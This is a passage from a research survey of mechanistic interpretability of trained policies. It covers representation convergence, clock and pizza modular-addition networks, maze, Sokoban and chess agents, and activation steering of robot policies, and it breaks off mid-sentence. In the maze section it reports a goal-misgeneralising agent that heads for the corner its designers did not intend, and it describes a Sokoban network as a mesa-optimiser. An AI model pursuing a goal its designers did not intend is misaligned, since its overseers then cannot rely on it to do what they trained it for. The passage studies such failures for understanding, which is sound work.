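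Each policy attempted the same maze or level repeatedly. The environment reset after every attempt, but the policy kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned on earlier attempts. Once a policy had found a good route, its hidden state settled into a closed loop that it repeated on each attempt. This happened with every combination of task, training method and architecture that Li and colleagues report.

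A loop of this kind is a limit cycle if nearby states converge to it. To test this, the researchers ran each policy twice, the second time with a tiny disturbance, and followed the distance δ between the runs. Their indicator is the average of ln(δ_{t+1}/δ_t) over 1,000 steps. If the distance shrinks by 10% per step, the indicator is ln 0.9, or about −0.11. The indicator was mostly below zero for trained policies, so disturbances died out, and above zero for random networks.

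Li and colleagues largely attribute the loops to repetition in the environment. A policy that keeps taking the same route keeps receiving the same observations, and a stable network with periodic input will usually settle into a periodic state. They add that repetition is not enough, because the loop must also produce the actions that lead to the observations driving it. Starting from 100,000 random hidden states, they found loops that meet this condition in trained networks but not in random ones.

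Their more informative result is that routes of similar length and direction had loops that lay close together in the space of hidden states. They represented each route through a maze as a map that is brightest along the route, so that similar routes give similar maps, and each loop by its centre. They then looked for pairs of linear combinations, one of the map values and one of the centre coordinates, that correlate with each other. Ten successive pairs all had correlations above 0.7. In a random network that had to output the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the first three pairs.

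An intervention supports the claim that the policy uses this arrangement. The researchers put a policy into the state for a good route, but kept only the best-correlated directions and randomised the rest. The policy typically settled on the route after about 50 steps, compared with about 250 when it had to explore. This advantage disappeared when they randomised only the best-correlated directions.

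This is the best evidence in these experiments that training policies by different methods leads to a similar internal organisation. It is still indirect, because the main analysis compares each policy's hidden states with behaviour, not with another policy's hidden states. Li and colleagues suggest that separate agents should converge because they all mirror the same behaviours, but correlations of 0.7 do not guarantee this. If a quantity inside policy X and a quantity inside policy Y each correlate at 0.7 with the same feature of a route, the correlation between the two quantities can be anything from −0.02 to 1. If each correlates at 0.95, it must be at least 0.8. The loops also depend on repeated episodes, and Li and colleagues do not establish what happens in tasks without them.

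### Equal accuracy after different training histories

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, gives evidence on the other side, from small image classifiers that recognise handwritten digits. The experiment starts with pairs of networks that have identical weights:

1. One network trains on the digits 0–4 and then on 5–9. The other trains on the same two sets in reverse order.
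2. Both then train on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.
3. At the first checkpoint where both reach at least 97% accuracy and differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points, the pair counts as matched.

Without the second step, the networks might differ simply because one had seen the digits 5–9 more recently. The history score is 1 minus the average similarity of the two networks' activations in two of their layers. The similarity measure is geometric and equals 1 when the two networks' activations in a layer differ at most in rotation and overall scale.

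Within 10,000 training updates, 16 of the 20 pairs matched. Their average history score was 0.139, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers to 3.06% of the images. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates, so further training on the same data did not remove the difference. The difference also remained when both networks learned all ten digits from the start but saw upright and rotated images in opposite orders.

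A 3% disagreement is large for networks this accurate. After 10,000 updates, the average error rates across all 20 pairs were 1.40% and 1.52%. Two networks can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement could not have been more than 2.92%, and it was 2.74%. If all these figures come from the same test images, the networks in a pair made almost entirely different mistakes. They therefore converged only in accuracy, the loosest of the standards for "same behaviour", and the experiment does not show that networks with the same input-output function kept different representations.

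The representations contained nearly the same information about the digits. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on their activations. With 500 examples per digit, accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two histories. With 25 examples per digit, it differed by about one point, but the evidence that this difference is real is weak.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from the order of the tasks, because the reported controls do not include pairs that trained on the tasks in the same order and differed only in a minor detail, such as the sequence of images within a task. If such pairs also scored around 0.14, the result would be better evidence that training is sensitive to small changes in general than that task order matters. Replacing the activation function with one that never fully blocks learning lowered the score after 50,000 updates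 from 0.155 to 0.115. The score fell in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to establish the cause.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, whose policies shared a relation between internal loops and behaviours. That relation could hold even in networks whose detailed geometry differs as much as that of Mutlu's networks did.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition allows a more exact comparison, because researchers can write down the procedures they believe the networks have learned. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo p = 59. Both of their procedures begin by placing each number a on a circle, at the point

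E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p,

where the whole number k sets the size of a step around the circle. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each step is 30°. The procedures differ in how they combine two such points:

- The clock adds the angles, which gives the point (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)). This requires multiplication, since cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
- The pizza takes the midpoint of the line between E_a and E_b. The midpoint lies at the angle w(a+b)/2, or directly opposite, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The network then doubles the angle, for which it needs only absolute values.

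The final step in both is to give each candidate answer c a score, or logit, and choose the highest:

Q_clock = cos(w(a+b−c))

Q_pizza = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

For the correct answer, the last cosine is 1. The clock's logit is therefore always 1, and the pizza's depends on the distance between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, each of these sums equals 2:

| Sum | Clock: logit of the correct answer | Pizza: logit of the correct answer |
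|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock. Their midpoint is the centre, so the pizza algorithm gives every answer a logit of 0 and can't distinguish the correct one. Real networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different values of k. Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network was 32.8% accurate when restricted to one circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

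Networks with constant attention, which cannot use attention to multiply, showed the pizza pattern, and networks with ordinary attention showed the clock pattern. The measure used to distinguish them is the spread of correct logits among inputs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all inputs. This ratio is near 0 if the difference explains almost all the variation in the correct logits. It was 0.17 for the example pizza network and 0.85 for the example clock network. In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

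This evidence is partly behavioural, since logits determine the output probabilities. The two networks choose the same answers but assign different probabilities to them. A policy that sampled its answers would make more mistakes on some sums than on others if it used the pizza algorithm with one circle.

In 2025, two papers from largely the same group of researchers disputed that the networks work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both kinds of network as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron follows a wave of one frequency and is active for a set of answers spaced at regular steps around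 the circle. A single frequency leaves many possible answers, but a combination of several frequencies identifies the correct one.

The paper proves that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. With m random frequencies, the correct logit exceeds all the others by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough when n = 59, and eleven are enough when n = 59,000. The number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically with n in trained networks of both types.

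This paper allows that the circuits underneath may be quite different, much as two programs can search a graph in the same order with different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the geometry is the same too. They assume that the input to each first-layer neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two waves always have the same phase, the neurons of one frequency together trace out a disc, with the points

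(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb).

This is twice the pizza's midpoint. If the phases are independent, the neurons trace a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which takes four dimensions to describe here. Under these assumptions, the clock's circle cannot occur.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined trained "clock" and "pizza" networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation among the neurons of one frequency, and the points formed the disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with the two attention types were also almost indistinguishable in which inputs activated their neurons most. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, learned the torus.

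The shared disc is good evidence against the original account of what the first layer computes in a clock network. The difference between 0.17 and 0.85 remains, because it is a difference in the outputs. Two networks can start with the same disc and process it differently, for instance by correcting more or less thoroughly for points near the centre. The claim that all the architectures use one class of shapes is also fairly loose, because it counts the disc as a flattened torus, and flattening loses information. An edit that moves the state of a torus network along one of the lost directions has no counterpart in the disc, so the two fail the test of a fixed two-way translation.

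### How the level of description affects the answer

Whether the clock and pizza networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of description. They choose the same answers and fit the same abstract algorithm, and their first layers have the same geometry, but their logits vary in different ways and their weights differ. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at all the coarser ones. The best level to use depends on the purpose. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong requires the logits, and the abstract algorithm is of little help. Transferring an edit of the first layer from one network to another requires knowing both the layer's geometry and what the later layers do with it. The same applies to recurrent networks, where a shared arrangement of fixed points can help predict what a network will remember without determining which units a steering vector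 should change.

In animals, whether two circuits do the same thing depends on which output the observer chooses. Paclet and Duprat give the example of two settings of a spinal circuit that bend the elbow by 43° and 47°. The settings are equivalent if the output is the approximate size of the movement, but not if it is the timing of the signals to the muscles. An earlier study that they discuss simulated twenty million versions of a crustacean circuit that produces a rhythm, and found the same rhythm in versions whose connection strengths differed by up to a factor of a hundred. Researchers have to disturb such versions to establish that they are interchangeable, because matching rhythms alone do not show this. Other researchers disturbed two circuits from a crab's stomach that behaved alike under normal conditions. The circuits behaved differently under one disturbance but remained indistinguishable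 under another.

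## Case studies of policies that play games

Experiments on hundreds of networks leave little time for any single one, so other researchers have studied one trained policy in depth. Games are convenient for this because their rules are simple, researchers can set up any position, and there is often an objectively best move. For a maze game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and chess, researchers have described both a policy's behaviour and its internal mechanisms, so we can ask what the mechanistic description added in each case.

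### A maze policy with two goals

The founding case study is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It takes a picture of a maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions (four moves and staying still). Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with PPO to reach cheese that they always placed in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

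Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the choice from outside. They ran the policy in 10,000 mazes and kept about 5,000 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The distances are:

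- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

The greater each of the three distances, the less likely the agent is to go for the cheese. The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square is surprising, because an efficient agent that can't walk through walls should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the policy more when it is visually close. The evidence for this is thin, though. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the two distances from the decision square are highly correlated. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 of Langosco's networks, which differ in the size of the training region. The other two distances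 had the expected effect in all 13, but the straight-line distance had no effect or the opposite effect in four.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each of which is a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels in which the high activations follow the cheese when it moves.

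To test whether the policy uses the channels, the researchers replaced the activations of all 11 with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, replacements from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such replacements changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but they also have some other influence.

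A broader version of the test gave a less clear result. Averaged over all the free squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. These averages are bound to be small because there is little to decide in most squares of a maze, but the contrast between 1.26 and 0.88 is also much weaker than the one between 40 and 11.

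Mini and colleagues then manually set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path there. In 13 × 13 mazes, this value averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11.

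These numbers are probabilities per step, not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the agent would take ten steps without deviating about 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 about 2.6% of the time. The agent can also arrive after a detour, which this measure does not count. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest targets.

Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network contains other cheese-tracking mechanisms that they did not find. I think this is likely, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because raising one activation only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces in a channel.

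They also steered the policy with two steering vectors. The cheese vector is the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. The top-right vector is the difference between a maze with a path to the extreme top-right corner and the original maze. Each vector worked in only one direction:

| | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | No change in the probability of going for the cheese | Much lower probability |
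| Top-right vector | Higher probability of going to the corner | No decrease |

The result for the cheese vector makes sense if the vector encodes the cheese's location. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would only repeat information the network already has. In most of the examples that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, but in at least one maze it did not. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first, so the vector is not a general "desire for cheese" that one can turn up or down.

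The internal study therefore provided a way to redirect the agent without changing the maze, but it did not improve predictions of when the agent would choose the corner. The three distances still predict that choice better. The 11 channels carry the location of the cheese, but Mini and colleagues did not find the part of the network that determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. The edit does not always redirect the agent, just as the cheese does not always attract it under the original policy.

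### Choosing among several targets

In a later experiment, a smaller network with five convolutional layers learned Heist, a related game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets, with a different strength for each, rather than each target having its own group of channels like the cheese channels.

One simple way to steer an agent is to add the same constant to every activation in a layer. Researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm, so that the agent could go straight to any of them. Without intervention, it went to the blue key 93% of the time. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way through the maze.

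Part of the explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the items. Raising all the activations therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. In a direct test, the researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time.

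However, this doesn't explain why lowering the activations leads to the red key. In an earlier layer, raising them by just 0.3 sent the agent there 75% of the time. Researchers have to find the right constant for each layer and target by trial and error, so the shift steers this policy effectively, but the reason it works isn't well understood. The contrast with the cheese channels also shows that findings about one maze policy may not carry over to a similar one, though the two networks differ in size as well as in the game they play.

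### Reading plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that plays the game very well. Its training is model-free, so it learns from reward which actions to take and has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. It still rivals systems that have them. It also solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, and its solve rate rose by 4.7% when researchers repeated the first observation ten times.

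Success rates and thinking time cannot establish that this behaviour is planning, even though it looks like it. Extra time would help any recurrent network whose state takes several steps to settle, including one that repeatedly applies rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside a DRC network. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

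Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about a square from its 32 numbers: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly. Giving the probes the neighbouring squares' numbers as well hardly helped, so the network stores this information square by square.

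The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over the network's internal steps. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In some levels, a longer route that worked replaced a short one that was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, the arrows predicted what it later did with steadily increasing accuracy. This links the benefit of thinking time to a change in the plan, which the solve rate alone could not show.

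Bush and colleagues changed the arrows to test whether the agent follows them. They designed levels with a short and a long solution, in which the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors of similar size.

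| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent walks the long way, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box goes the long way, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box goes the long way, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did better than one might expect, and their results varied so much between sets that some sets must have worked quite often. Disturbing the short route in any way may therefore produce part of the effect. This doesn't explain the result for the boxes in layer 3, where random vectors almost always failed, and that result is the most convincing in the table.

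Bush and colleagues also examined the network at 50 points early in its training. The better the probes could decode a plan at a given point, the more additional levels the agent solved when it had extra time to compute before acting. They report similar evidence of planning for an agent with a different architecture and for an agent that plays a version of Pac-Man.

### How the network builds a plan

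Probes can find a plan without revealing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained in detail how a separately trained network with the same architecture makes its plans. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many represent the plan directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. They call these path channels. There are 59, counting those for the agent's own movement and those that combine several directions.

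The plan grows through the convolutional kernels, small blocks of weights that connect each square to its neighbours. In a simplified example, a corridor has five squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The plan is complete when the "box right" channel is active on squares 1 to 4.

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate the channel next to the key objects, on square 1 (where the box is) and square 4 (just before the target).
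2. A forward kernel passes activation one square to the right, to square 2. A backward kernel passes it one square to the left, to square 3. The two segments now meet.
3. If there is an obstacle on the way, it produces a negative activation. The same kernels carry this back along the segment and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is left.

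Other kernels pass activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another, which lets a route turn. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so routes turn mainly when they cannot continue straight.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by erasing what they had stored from the previous move, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. For the channels that track the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probe probably did worse because it also gives weight to channels that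 merely correlate with the plan.

Researchers can use this explanation to predict the effect of a new intervention. If kernels build the plan one square at a time, stronger kernels should sustain longer routes. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels' weights by 1.4 and replaced its final layers, which accept only one board size, with a simple probe. The result covers only one level, but nobody would have thought of the weight change from watching the agent play.

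The agent prefers short routes, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, its path channels don't represent length. The agent normally chooses a short route because the route's two halves meet first. Without this explanation, its preference and the small penalty for every step in its training reward might suggest that it compares the lengths of routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

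They then describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The evidence that the network constructs, prunes and selects plans is strong. They also suggest that the activations in the path channels act as a learned value function, but this description is looser, and they list several ways in which the activations differ from an ordinary value function.

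### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a search program, which explores their consequences. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network chooses a move after a single pass through 15 layers, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. The rating doesn't show whether this strength comes from look-ahead, meaning that the network takes into account moves it would make later, or from a large stock of patterns that tend to be good, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

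Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning line of play. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because those might not require look-ahead, and those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In each, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which made three tests possible:

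- They changed one detail of the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands was unusually important. Replacing its activations after layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average. This is equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, apart from the changed square and the one where the first move lands, lowered it by only 0.55.
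- One attention head often moves information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting the single number that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. That was a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together.
- A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%.

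The 92% applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it does not estimate how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece. The results were weaker in the other 17% of the chosen puzzles.

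*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes predicted the seventh move with low accuracy, though still better than with a random network. Cruz also reports evidence that the network considers more than one line of play, since disrupting the squares of one line often led it to choose the other.

The network's internal processing depended heavily on the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. If all three moves landed on the same square, two other heads mattered more. If the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, no single head had a strong effect. In that last case, look-ahead may be absent or spread over many heads.

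### Correct moves that the last layers override

Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined those puzzles with the logit lens, which passes a middle layer's activations directly to the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. This gives each layer its own chess-playing policy. In a tournament among these policies, ratings rose from about 350 at the input to about 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 for the full network.

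Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when a middle layer's policy chooses the winning move but the full network does not. Using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and 87% have a winning line that involves a sacrifice. In 68% of them, Leela instead plays a quiet move, which neither captures nor gives check.

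To test whether look-ahead fails in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and got much the same results. The square of the third move and the transfer through the attention head were still unusually important. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step and dropped from first only in the block of neurons that follows.

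Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To check this, they used formulas from an older chess program that score a position for properties such as the safety of one's king. For each layer's policy, they calculated the expected change in the score:

Σₘ π(m) · Δcₘ,

where π(m) is the probability of move m and Δcₘ is the change in the score that m causes. For example, if a policy plays a move that improves king safety by 40 points three quarters of the time, and otherwise plays one that reduces it by 60, the result is 30 − 15 = 15. By this measure, early and middle layers favoured attack, and late layers increasingly favoured defence.

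They then steered the network in the opposite direction. The most effective intervention came one layer before the end and reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on a general set of 10,000. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, the steered network solved 71.7%. Steering with random vectors had much less effect.

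This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% does not measure how many failures it causes. With the same intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no correct answer to override. Pushing a network towards aggressive moves will help with puzzles in general, because so many have aggressive solutions. The intervention also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved, while it newly solved 519.

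Leela's network is trained to imitate the search program's choice of moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of it went to the correct move, so the override goes against the training objective. They think that the network learned a caution that is sensible in ordinary games and also applies it in rare positions where caution is wrong. Removing the last layer would not fix this, because the policy plays far worse overall without it.

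### Why finding an algorithm does not predict the move

Both results about Leela can be true because look-ahead is one of several influences on the output. Suppose, as a simplification, that the log-odds of a sacrifice against a quiet move are the sum of two contributions, one from look-ahead and one from everything else. In two positions, look-ahead contributes +3 in favour of the sacrifice, but the other influences differ:

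| | Other influences | Log-odds with look-ahead | Log-odds without look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | −1 | +2 (88% sacrifice) | −1 (27%) |
| Position 2 | −4 | −1 (27% sacrifice) | −4 (2%) |

Removing look-ahead lowers the log-odds of the sacrifice by 3 in both positions, so an intervention would show look-ahead to be equally important in both, even though the network prefers the sacrifice only in the first. This is why the tests of Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on solved and forgotten puzzles. They measure whether look-ahead makes the correct move more likely, but not whether it does so enough for the network to prefer that move.

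To predict Leela's move from the network's internals, we would need to know the size of every contribution in the given position, and nobody has such an account. Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements its caution, and the chess properties they measured are only stand-ins for whatever it represents. For most purposes, a behavioural rule such as "Leela tends to miss sacrifices" is a more useful guide to its mistakes than knowing that it looks ahead.

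A behavioural test alone could have suggested that the failures were not due to a lack of ability. Besides its moves, Leela's network outputs an estimate of the chance of winning. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The internal tests added evidence that the correct move had been the leading candidate earlier in the same pass, and showed roughly where it lost that lead.

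### From one policy to others

One well-studied policy is enough to refute a general claim. The Sokoban studies found a model-free agent that builds plans and acts on them, which refuted the previously reasonable view that model-free training produces only reflexes. Interventions can also establish that a part of the policy under study has a causal role. But a single case is very weak evidence of how common the mechanism is.

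The Sokoban result has the best support beyond one network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks that differed only in their random seed. If a fraction p of networks trained this way have a mechanism, the chance of finding it in five out of five is p⁵. This is 5% when p is about 0.55, so five successes are still compatible with the mechanism being absent from about 45% of networks. Showing with the same confidence that at least 95% of networks have it would take 59 successes in a row. Even that would apply only to networks with the same architecture and training.

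For the other policies, behavioural findings have been easier to extend than internal ones. Mini and colleagues repeated their regression on networks with other training regions but searched for cheese channels in only one network. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela but tested the cause in only one version.

The choice of cases also makes it hard to generalise. Mini and colleagues chose their network because it misgeneralises, Bush and colleagues chose an agent that already behaved as if it planned, and Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. These were sensible places to search for a mechanism, but researchers would find one less often in policies chosen at random.

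## Steering experiments with robot policies

Researchers edited the activations of the maze, Sokoban and chess networks mainly to test explanations. Robotics researchers use similar edits to make unreliable policies succeed more often. These policies are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into motor commands. A typical VLA combines a large network pretrained on images and text with a smaller network, the action expert, that produces the movements. World-action models are similar but also predict how the scene will change, often as video.

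Many of these models generate movements by denoising. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, starts with random numbers in place of the next few actions and refines them in several steps until they form a usable movement. The same images and instruction can therefore lead to different movements, depending on the starting noise.

Success rates on standard tasks give a clear test of steering. A simulator can check automatically whether a robot has completed a task, such as putting a bowl on a plate, so researchers can run a policy hundreds of times with and without an intervention, keeping its weights fixed, and compare the results. A common benchmark is LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its suites include Spatial, which varies where things are; Object, which varies which object the robot has to handle; and Goal, which varies what the robot has to do.

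### Choosing the noise

In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) steer a closed policy by learning which noise to feed it. The main difficulty is the number of entries in the noise input. In Cosmos3-Edge, a world-action model, the noise for the video alone has 506,880 entries. Nearly all random vectors of this kind with N entries have a length close to √N, so the model has hardly ever received noise of any other length. Cosmos3-Edge failed when they made the noise more than 5% longer or shorter. DreamZero-14B, another world-action model, tolerated noise from 0.1 to 1.2 times the usual length.

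Their method keeps the length almost constant and reduces the choice to 32 numbers:

1. Before training, draw 32 random noise patterns and keep them fixed.
2. At each decision, a small network called the actor receives the observation and outputs 32 numbers. These combine the patterns into a direction d of length 1.
3. Mix this direction with fresh random noise ε to get z = √(1 − s²)·ε + s·√N·d, where s, between 0 and 1, is the steering strength.
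4. Give z to the frozen policy, carry out the resulting movement, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the actor according to the reward.

The weights in step 3 keep the expected squared length at N. With N = 100 and s = 0.6, the mixture 0.8ε + 6d has an expected squared length of 64 + 36 = 100. Adding 6d to the full noise would give 136, making the vector about 17% too long. When Liu and colleagues steered Cosmos3-Edge by plain addition, stronger steering made it fail.

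Combinations of 32 random patterns can include useful noise inputs, even though the noise has half a million dimensions. If 20% of all noise inputs would improve the outcome in some situation, the chance that no combination of the patterns does so is at most 0.8³², or about 0.08%. Liu and colleagues did not measure what share of noise inputs would help in robot tasks, and the calculation doesn't show that training will find the good combinations. In practice, using 256 patterns instead of 32 brought no consistent improvement.

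The simulation experiments covered ten model-task combinations, using three world-action models. LoRN raised the average success rate from 43.0% to 69.2%. DSRL, an earlier method in which the actor sets the action noise directly, reached 50.1%. Much of LoRN's advantage probably comes from steering the video noise, since redrawing it changed the robot's actions 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as redrawing the action noise did. However, a large effect on the actions does not guarantee success, and DSRL did better on one combination.

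Liu and colleagues also trained actors in a simulated copy of a two-armed robot station and used them on the real station without further training:

| Real-robot task | Unsteered | DSRL | LoRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 0/10 | 4/10 | 6/10 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 0/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Pass a cube between arms, then put it in a bowl | 3/10 | – | 8/10 |

In total, LoRN raised the number of successes from 3 to 18 out of 30, which is good evidence that noise steering works on physical robots. Ten trials per task are too few to show that LoRN is better than DSRL on physical robots.

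The handover task also shows that the method is limited to movements the policy can produce. The released version of π0.5 failed all 120 simulated and all ten real attempts at this task. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 50 simulated demonstrations before steering, and the 3/10 in the table is for the fine-tuned policy.

### Adding a direction from successful and failed runs

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, steer from inside. They record the activations of π0.5's action expert during up to ten successful and ten failed runs of a task. Every step of a successful run counts as normal. A step of a failed run counts as a failure once the robot's hand has left the region that the successful runs passed through. A simple classifier then learns to estimate

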